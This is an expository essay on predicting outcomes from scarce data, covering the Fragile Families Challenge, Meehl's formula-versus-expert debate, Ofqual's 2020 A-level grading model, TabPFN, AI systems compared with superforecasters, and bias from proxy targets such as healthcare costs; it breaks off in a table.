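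However, no method could have supplied records from before COVID-19 existed. That shortage ended as hospitals treated more patients. But vaccines and new treatments then changed the risks, so even a well-built model from spring 2020 would have needed updating.

#### Adversaries

Unlike storms, people can change what they do when they know about a prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that in war, once an algorithm becomes good at solving a problem, a capable enemy will try to change the problem. If one side's software recognises tanks by their outline, for example, the other side has a reason to alter the outline. The enemy may also poison the training data by planting misleading examples. Goldfarb and Lindsay also predict attacks on the people who guide the systems, through disinformation and attempts to divide allies.

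These are expectations about future wars rather than findings, but Narayanan and Salganik describe similar behaviour in peacetime. Traders act on any information that helps predict share prices, which makes the next movement harder to predict. A government that can see a war coming has reason to try to avoid it. New records help with such shifts only until the other side changes its behaviour again, which it may do precisely because the algorithm has adapted.

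### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of whether rich data make people's lives predictable (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children, tested the children's abilities and visited their homes. The organisers gave participants in the challenge 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the children's lives from birth to age nine.

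The task was to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen: the child's school grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Participants trained their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers held back the other half to test the predictions. Since the training and test families came from the same study and the same years, the task involved no distribution shift and was easier than a real forecast.

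The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. They scored each entry by comparing its squared errors with those from giving every family the average outcome in the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the entry) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

A perfect entry would score 1, and one no more accurate than predicting the average would score 0. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports that the best scores were about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5 percent smaller.

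The organisers also tried a simple regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others, although the entrants could use thousands of variables and far more complex methods.

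The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. Every team struggled to predict outcomes for the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, particularly when the outcome is rare. In the training data, 6 percent of families had been evicted, compared with 21 percent for job loss and 23 percent for job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that such differences make the scores hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly split families into two equal groups, one with a 2 percent risk of eviction and the other with a 10 percent risk. Its R² would be less than 0.03, but a charity might find that fivefold difference very helpful.

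### Why the predictions were poor

The sociologist Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise way to tell these two explanations apart.

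In a large group of children with identical answers to all 12,942 questions, grades at fifteen would still differ. The best prediction for each child is the group's average grade, and the differences between the children's grades and that average are the irreducible error. An algorithm whose prediction differs from the average adds learning error, which combines bias and variance. The expected squared error is the sum of irreducible error and learning error.

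More families would reduce only the learning error. More variables could reduce the irreducible error, but might increase the learning error because the algorithm would have more to learn from the same number of families. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 combinations, far more than all the people who have ever lived.

The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the features had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best entry had predicted. Some children had experienced events after age nine that no earlier survey could have recorded. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork suffered. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended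 online school from the basement and often played video games there. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

Other gaps were avoidable in principle. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents gave her a home. The survey had not recorded this support. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and being so frightened that she couldn't concentrate in class.

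These stories show how good data can miss something important, but not how much of the total error each kind of gap explains. Almost any disappointing school year will seem to have a cause in hindsight, and other children may have lost a parent and kept their grades up. The researchers reduced the risk of explaining results in hindsight by not telling the main interviewer the child's predicted or actual grades. They also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

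"Irreducible" here means impossible to reduce with these features. When a child was nine, nobody could have known that the father would later die, but a survey at fourteen would have recorded the death. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, considers it plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over a six-year gap. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) also attributes the poor predictions to the long gap, and to sparse and noisy outcome data. Narayanan and Salganik note that landlords vary greatly in how readily they evict people, so even detailed records will predict evictions poorly if they cover only tenants.

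Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Challenge does not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. It would show this only if the best entries came close to the best possible prediction from the available features, and if the low scores were not due to missing features or a poorly measured outcome. The teams tried a wide range of methods, but the sample was small for so many variables. The teams' similar results don't prove that they came close to the best possible prediction, because all 160 had the same shortage of families and could have fallen short in the same way. The families were also poorer than average, and adolescence is a volatile time. The paper cites Zheng and Cheng, who reached an R² of 0.53 when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the narrower conclusion that predictions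 of individual lives from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

### Later attempts to predict lives

Scores were low for most other outcomes too. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the models improved R² by only 0.01 over a regression with a single feature. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62), but sex and height at age nine alone predicted height about as well as the winning models.

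Poor measurement probably explains some of the difficulty. Combining several survey answers tends to cancel out random errors, and outcomes measured this way had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. However, Cantrell and colleagues used only 2,121 families, so their results can't rule out sample size as an explanation.

A Dutch competition tested the effect of sample size much more directly. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). One version of the task used government registers, with about 4 million people in the training set. The other used a survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set, but it included a question about whether they intended to have children.

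The competition scored entries by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall (R, the share of actual parents the model identified). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1.

| Prediction method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from the registers | 55 percent | 64 percent | 0.59 |
| Best model from the survey | 91 percent | 66 percent | 0.76 |

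Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. When the researchers applied both models to the same people, the register model had the larger squared error. The register model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, so a shortage of cases was not the main obstacle for this outcome and these methods. The survey's advantage came largely from its question about intentions. A regression using that answer alone scored 0.64.

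Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much chance limits such predictions. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions determined whether they tried for a child, and left conception, the survival of the pregnancy and contraceptive failure to chance. Even a model given all the information except the chance events scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to contraceptive failure. The best real model scored 0.76. Chance in reproduction therefore explains part of the shortfall, and the rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods or chance elsewhere in life, such as an unexpected break-up. Some of what the simulation treats as chance may become predictable with medical or genetic data.

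The Dutch competition included a large language model trained further on life histories written as text. It scored 0.57 on the register task, slightly below the best conventional model. Language models have done better on other tasks. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted one with the histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey, then used it to predict a person's next life event and their age when it would happen. The model got both right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

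Most of that gain was in timing. The language model predicted the right type of event in 61.6 percent of cases, compared with 58.2 percent for XGBoost. Many life events also follow a set order, such as the start and end of military service, so predicting the next one is quite different from predicting a child's grades six years ahead. Still, the result suggests that part of the error in earlier work was learning error, which a model trained on other text can reduce without more survey participants.

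Language models can also turn material that surveys rarely use into data for prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied them to essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The same may not hold for today's pupils. But an essay can contain information that no one thought to ask about, and extracting it reduces uncertainty that would remain with the survey answers alone.

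## Where the missing knowledge can come from

The argument for relying on people when data are scarce has four steps:

1. Every prediction rests partly on data and partly on assumptions about how those data relate to the new case.
2. The fewer relevant cases there are, the more the prediction depends on the assumptions.
3. The assumptions must come from outside those cases.
4. Only people can supply them.

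The first step is sound, because even a hospital that only counts how many similar patients came back has to choose which patients count as similar and assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's. Simple arithmetic supports the second. The third is also true, although another hospital's records are as much "outside those cases" as a doctor's experience is. The fourth was nearly true when the only alternative to an expert was a table of past cases, but it is now much harder to defend.

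### How prior knowledge changes an estimate

Prior knowledge is whatever someone knows or assumes before examining the data at hand. Suppose doctors expect 10 percent of patients with a rare condition to be readmitted, and are as confident of this as if they had already seen 20 such patients, two of whom came back. Five real patients then go home, and three return. The simplest way to combine the two sources is to add the imaginary patients to the real ones:

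estimate = (prior events + observed events) / (prior cases + observed cases) = (2 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 20 percent

The five patients alone would have given 60 percent. If 300 of 500 patients had returned, the same prior would have given (2 + 300) / (20 + 500), or 58 percent. The prior has 80 percent of the weight with five patients and about 4 percent with 500.

Whether adding the prior helps depends on how wrong it is. If the true rate is 10 percent, an estimate from five patients alone has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and adding the prior cuts this to less than 3. If the true rate is 60 percent, the combined estimate will average 20 percent, which is 40 points too low. But the prior doesn't have to be very accurate to help. With five patients, the combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the raw rate whenever the true rate is between about 2 and 36 percent.

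The formula works the same way whether the two events in 20 cases come from a specialist's opinion, a published study from another country, or the readmission rate among the hospital's other patients. The lasso, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, also expresses a prior belief that most features matter little, and people can supply that belief without knowing anything about the disease.

### Equal weights

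In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for a method that needs very little human knowledge. People choose the variables and decide whether a higher value of each makes the outcome more or less likely. They then put the variables on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. Because the method doesn't estimate the weights from data, it can't overfit them.

Equal weights are usually wrong, but the error often costs little. Suppose the ideal score for readmission would count past admissions (a) twice as heavily as frailty (b), with both on the same scale. If r is the correlation between a and b, the correlation between the ideal score, 2a + b, and the equal-weight score, a + b, is

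(3 + 3r) / √((5 + 4r)(2 + 2r))

The correlation with the ideal score is 0.95 if the two variables are unrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.5. Getting a sign wrong does far more damage, because subtracting frailty instead of adding it lowers the correlation with the ideal score to 0.32 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Knowing roughly which variables matter, and in which direction, is therefore very useful when there are too few cases to estimate exact weights.

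The sociologist Ernest Burgess used a sum of this kind in the 1920s while working with the Illinois parole board. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method, using a cut-off of ten favourable factors, with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists.

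| Source of prediction | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85 percent | 30 percent |
| Second psychiatrist | 80 percent | 51 percent |
| Sum of 21 factors | 86 percent | 51 percent |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", but the sum gave a prediction for every man. The sum did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction.

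Burgess had records to guide his choice of factors. Someone with few records would have to choose from general knowledge, which can also work well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. In all these methods, people contribute their knowledge once, when they build the formula. None of this is a reason for people to correct the formula's predictions case by case.

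### Meehl and the broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether formulas or experts predict more accurately when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will pass. He concluded that formulas would do at least as well. Recht cites two later reviews that support his conclusion. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas were better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, experts were substantially better in less than 6 percent, and the rest were close. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that 52 percent of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods and 10 percent favoured experts.

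These totals combine formulas built from thousands of cases with formulas built from fifty, so they don't show what happens as data become scarce. But experts face the same shortage. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out in 1952 that doctors choose treatments based on what they have seen before, perhaps in "only two or three cases". If patients differed too much for statistics to help, he argued, the doctor's experience would be no guide either. A doctor who has met only three people with a rare condition may still understand how the disease works, which can give her an advantage over an algorithm trained on the same three records. But she learned this from textbooks and other patients, so a model given that knowledge could in principle use it too.

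Meehl's best-known exception involves Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. A formula that lacks this fact still gives 90 percent, while anyone who has seen the leg would say close to zero. Nobody needs records of other professors with broken legs to work this out, so people can sometimes predict well without any directly relevant cases.

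Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but wanted to count how often they are right when they think they have. For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the formula is correct exactly when the formula is wrong. If the formula is right 90 percent of the time, overrides chosen at random will be right only 10 percent of the time. To improve accuracy, overrides must be right more than half the time. A doctor who overrides the formula only for broken legs will easily manage this, but one who overrides it whenever a patient seems unusual may not. Experiments on overrides test how often people succeed.

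### The conditions under which formulas win

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition once people agree on the rules of the comparison. There must be a short list of possible outcomes, the expert and the formula must have the same machine-readable data, and people must judge both by their average score. The future must also resemble the past.

The proof begins by grouping people whose recorded features, x, are identical. Let q be the share of a group who have the outcome, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for predicting p when the outcome does or does not happen. The group's average penalty for a prediction p is

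q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction for the group depends only on q and the scoring rule, because nothing else appears in this expression. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is q, the group's own rate, as it was with the penalty used to train the readmission algorithm. An expert who gives different answers for two people with the same record can only do worse on average, unless she knows something the record leaves out.

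However, the proof concerns the best rule someone could choose after seeing all the outcomes, and doesn't supply that rule in advance. If a group has only five past patients, the observed rate may be far from q, and an expert with a good prior could easily be closer. Recht also warns that formulas predict less well when data are missing or features are uninformative, and that they become less accurate as populations change. He notes that neither the expert nor the formula has a good basis for prediction when new cases are completely unlike past experience.

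Experts used to have a larger advantage over algorithms, because algorithms need machine-readable data and in 1954 that excluded most of what a doctor saw and heard. Large language models can now process health records, so if a nurse writes down that a patient has broken a leg, the algorithm may be able to use it. Experts keep their advantage only for information that nobody has recorded.

Scarce data therefore make the formula worse without making the person better. Whether the formula or the person then predicts more accurately depends on the quality of their outside knowledge, and somebody has to check which does. In 2020, English exam officials had to choose between the two with no way to check.

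### The A-level grades of 2020

A levels are the exams that most English pupils headed for university take at about 18. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced them. In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research had found that teachers are better at putting pupils in order than at predicting their grades.

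For large groups, the model worked roughly like this:

1. It took the school's results in the subject over recent years. In one worked example, 17 of 89 pupils had an A or A*, which is 19.1 percent.
2. It adjusted this distribution if the current pupils had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than the earlier pupils had. National records supplied the size of the adjustment. In one subject, for example, 36.1 percent of pupils from the top tenth at 16 went on to get an A*, compared with 9.2 percent from the next tenth.
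3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

A pupil's own results at 16 counted only towards the group's distribution. The grade that the teacher had proposed didn't count at all.

#### Small groups

This method needs a group large enough for its past results to mean something, so Ofqual treated small groups differently. It measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of the current entry and the historical entry:

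H = 1 / (0.5/current entry + 0.5/historical entry)

A school with 20 pupils this year and a historical entry of 5 would have an H of 8. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, which is sensible because having too few pupils in either group makes the prediction unreliable.

Ofqual first considered a formula much like the one for the readmission prior. The estimate would be (H × P + 6 × f) / (H + 6), where P is the share of pupils who would get a certain grade or better according to the model, and f is the share according to the teachers. The teachers' grades would count as much as six pupils. But the teachers' generosity would then still have some effect on large groups, for which Ofqual wanted the model alone to set the distribution. So Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and let the model set the distribution if H was above 15. Between those thresholds,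 the weight on the teachers' grades fell linearly from 100 percent to zero. Schools with no past results in a subject also kept their teachers' grades.

Suppose the model predicts that 50 percent of a group will get at least a B, and the teachers say 80 percent. The two rules give these results:

| H | First formula | Rule that Ofqual used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 | 61 percent | 65 percent |
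| 15 | 59 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 | 55 percent | 50 percent |

The final rule gave teachers more influence in the smallest groups than the first formula would have, and less influence in groups of 15 or more. It affected many schools, as about 53 percent of all combinations of a school and an A-level subject had an H of 15 or less in 2019.

Ofqual knew the teachers' grades were generous. Using them for everyone would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Ofqual still used teachers' grades for small groups, because it judged that no statistical model could reliably predict results for so few pupils. It couldn't tell which small groups had generous teachers. It also decided not to keep the national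 results level by lowering the grades of larger groups, because that would have penalised pupils for being in a large class.

#### Who gained

Pupils in small groups gained, and small groups were more common at independent (fee-paying) schools. FFT Education Datalab (2020) estimated that about one in ten A-level entries from independent schools was in a subject with five or fewer entrants at that school, a higher share than at other types of school. Independent schools also had the largest rise in the share of A and A* grades. FFT Education Datalab thought the small-group rule probably explained most of this rise, but called that a working hypothesis, because changes in pupils' earlier results or subject choices could also have contributed. One reader replied that the relative increase was similar at both types of school, at 10.8 percent for independent schools and 10.1 percent for state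 comprehensives.

The model's adjustments did not all favour better-off pupils. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for pupils of higher socio-economic status at A and A*, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades.

At the same school, a pupil taking three unpopular subjects could keep all the grades her teachers gave her, while an equally good pupil taking three popular ones lost a grade in each. The second pupil's results depended on how earlier pupils had done, and Cuthbert (2020), in *A-Levels 2020*, considered this dependence the basic injustice of the scheme. He also doubted that the method was precise enough. The share of A and A* grades in a subject at a school typically varied by 12 to 14 percentage points from one year to the next, even in groups of 20 or more. Luck alone could explain much of this variation. If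 each pupil has a one in four chance of an A, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A threshold of 15 pupils was therefore quite favourable to the model.

Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90 percent of grades to within one grade. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that the teachers' rankings were correct, and a difference of one grade can determine whether a university accepts someone.

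#### The withdrawal and what later studies found

Pupils received their results on 13 August. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead of the model's came on 17 August, according to Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). The few pupils whose grade from the model was higher kept it.

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but they were related to pupils' backgrounds and schools in mostly the same way as exam results had been. Small groups received slightly more generous grades than large ones, perhaps because their teachers had less consistent past results to compare them with. Together, all the characteristics of pupils and schools other than earlier results explained less than 1 percent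 of the variation in A-level grades.

Earlier results predicted the teachers' grades slightly better than they predicted normal exam results. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers may not have allowed for luck on the exam day, or may have relied too heavily on a pupil's past record. Nobody can tell which, because none of these pupils took the exams. Teachers' predictions for university applications can be checked against exam results, and Wyness found in 2016 that 75 percent of applicants did worse in their best three A levels than their teachers had predicted.

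The small-group rule shows how easily people can jump from the second step of the argument to the fourth. Ofqual had good reason to distrust a model based on data from only five pupils, but that was no evidence that the teachers' grades were accurate. Data from larger schools offered a third source of knowledge, because it showed how generous teachers were on average. Ofqual could have allowed for this by lowering all small-group grades slightly, although this would also have lowered the grades of pupils whose teachers had been careful.

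### Models that learn from invented tables

An algorithm can also get its prior knowledge by training on other data first. TabPFN, a neural network for data in rows and columns, belongs to a family called prior-data fitted networks, which learn from tables that a computer has invented. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A program makes up a table. It draws random links between variables, generates rows from them, adds noise and chooses one column as the target.
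2. It hides the target in some of the rows.
3. The network predicts the hidden values from the complete rows, and training adjusts the network to reduce its errors.
4. The process repeats with a huge number of other tables, each with different links.

A hospital can then give the trained network its own small table of past patients, along with the records of new ones. The network predicts the new patients' outcomes without further training. The invented tables serve the same purpose as the 20 imaginary patients in the readmission example. They contain no facts about any disease, but the network learns from them what kinds of patterns tables tend to contain, and how often an apparent pattern in a small table is a coincidence.

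van Leeuwen and van Erp, in *When Data Is Scarce*, tested such networks with fewer than 500 cases. In one set of experiments, they used simulated data and gave the competing statistical models two advantages. These models had the correct form of the relationship from the start, and they had priors that contained accurate information about the numbers to estimate. The networks were competitive even when these priors were strong. The researchers then took small samples from TabArena, a standard collection of test tables, and the networks outperformed both regression and methods based on decision trees.

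The latest version also does well with much larger tables. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that it outperforms all other models on TabArena. On tables with up to a million rows and 200 features, it beats tree-based models tuned for eight hours. It was trained only on synthetic data.

These results weaken the claim that scarce data call for a specialist, but they don't refute it. The tests compared the networks with statistical models, not doctors. A strong prior in a simulation is a fair substitute for an expert only if the expert can express what she knows as numbers. Tests on samples from one table also avoid distribution shift, so they don't show how well a network would predict after the hospital changed its discharge policy. And a good average score doesn't guarantee stable predictions for individuals, as the models of heart-attack risk showed.

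In one sense, people still supply the assumptions, because someone wrote the program that generates the artificial tables. But unlike an expert working with the hospital, that person wrote it once for every future user, without knowing anything about the hospital or its patients.

### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments allow a more direct comparison with people. Competitors predict future events, such as the result of an election, for which there may be no table of similar cases. The best human competitors, called superforecasters, combine general knowledge with research on each question. Language models also have general knowledge, learned from large amounts of text, such as the fact that someone who has just broken a leg probably won't go to the cinema. The systems built around them can search for recent news.

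#### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require a judgment about a one-off event. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

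A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the other systems had values of about 0.15. Values this high mean that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference either way. The Forecasting Research Institute says its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

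*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises several objections. The human forecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise theirs. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, were nothing like the sparse-data problems that clients bring. AI systems may also be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

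Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did no better than the market at predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before a rate cut in September 2025, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. A single correct forecast doesn't show much, since someone who always rounds 93 percent up to 100 will also usually seem more accurate than the market.

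The objection about copying matters most here, because a market price summarises what many other forecasters believe. If AI systems mainly repeat that price, their knowledge still comes from people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, measured how much the systems added to the information in the prices. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50.

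| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better without the price than if they had answered 50 percent every time. When they were given the price, they still did worse than if they had repeated it. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The best AI system therefore seems to add about as much to the crowd's knowledge as the best people do.

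#### Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
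|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Good Judgment published its objections in July 2026, it could still cite Metaculus as saying that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. Wilson (2026) published the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, in September. It covered 297 scored questions, and Metaculus gave the bots' score a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer results, published on 1 December in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, were closer still, with a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between professionals and bots.

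The best human forecasters still have an advantage. In the summer, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. The bots vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An organisation that replaces its forecasters with an average bot should not expect results like those of the top ten bots.

#### Where AI forecasters still struggle

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers an explanation for the bots' progress. He believes that AI systems generally have worse judgment than people and lack the knowledge that comes from living in the world. But he now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for research they have no time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with the company that built it, so he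 has an interest in the conclusion, but the Metaculus scores are consistent with it.

AI systems may do less well on conditional questions, which matter most for decisions. For example, a hospital considering a new discharge policy wants to know what would happen to readmissions if it adopted the policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

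Human experience has not prevented errors in forecasting AI progress, a subject with few useful precedents. Alexander notes that both people and AI systems have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

People still have an advantage when they know a fact that no system has access to. For example, a nurse may know that a patient's daughter has just moved in to look after him. But the nurse may not be best placed to judge how much that fact changes the risk.

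## Choosing what the algorithm should predict

When a hospital sends nurses to visit discharged patients, its goal is for the patients to recover safely at home. Its records have no column for safe recovery, so the algorithm's builders had it predict emergency readmission instead. A prediction target that stands in for a goal is called a proxy.

This proxy usually agrees with the goal, because most patients who come back as emergencies have not recovered well. But a patient who dies at home after ten days never comes back, so in the records she looks the same as a patient who recovered. So does a patient who falls ill again and goes to a different hospital. If such patients have features in common, the algorithm will learn to give people like them low scores, and the better it predicts readmission, the more reliably it will do this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which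 its authors piloted on 30-day readmission models, calls this label bias ("label" is another word for target). One of its questions is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

Choosing a target is a value judgment, although it can look technical because builders pick from whatever the database contains. The nurses will visit different people depending on the target. If it is readmission, they visit patients who are likely to return for any reason. If it is days spent in hospital, they visit fewer people with brief problems and more with long illnesses. If it is death within a year, many visits will go to people whom a nurse can comfort but not cure. Whoever picks the target decides which of these patients should come first, whether or not anyone discusses it.

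### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

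Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

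To measure bias, the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, an unbiased score should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E means the average. In other words, two groups with equal scores should be equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

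The researchers then compared costs instead of health, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients; among the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have approved it.

Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. If each extra condition added $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient would have about 0.9 more chronic conditions than a White patient with the same predicted cost, even if the algorithm predicted costs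 perfectly.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would also have passed conventional validity tests, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The comparison with chronic conditions exposed the problem only because someone had first decided that the score should measure illness.

#### What happened with other targets

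Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same features with the same method, changing only the target, and tested them on patients kept out of the training data. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm scored highest and gives their share of all the costs and illness in the test group.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3 percent |
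|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 percent | 18.7 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2 percent | 21.5 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
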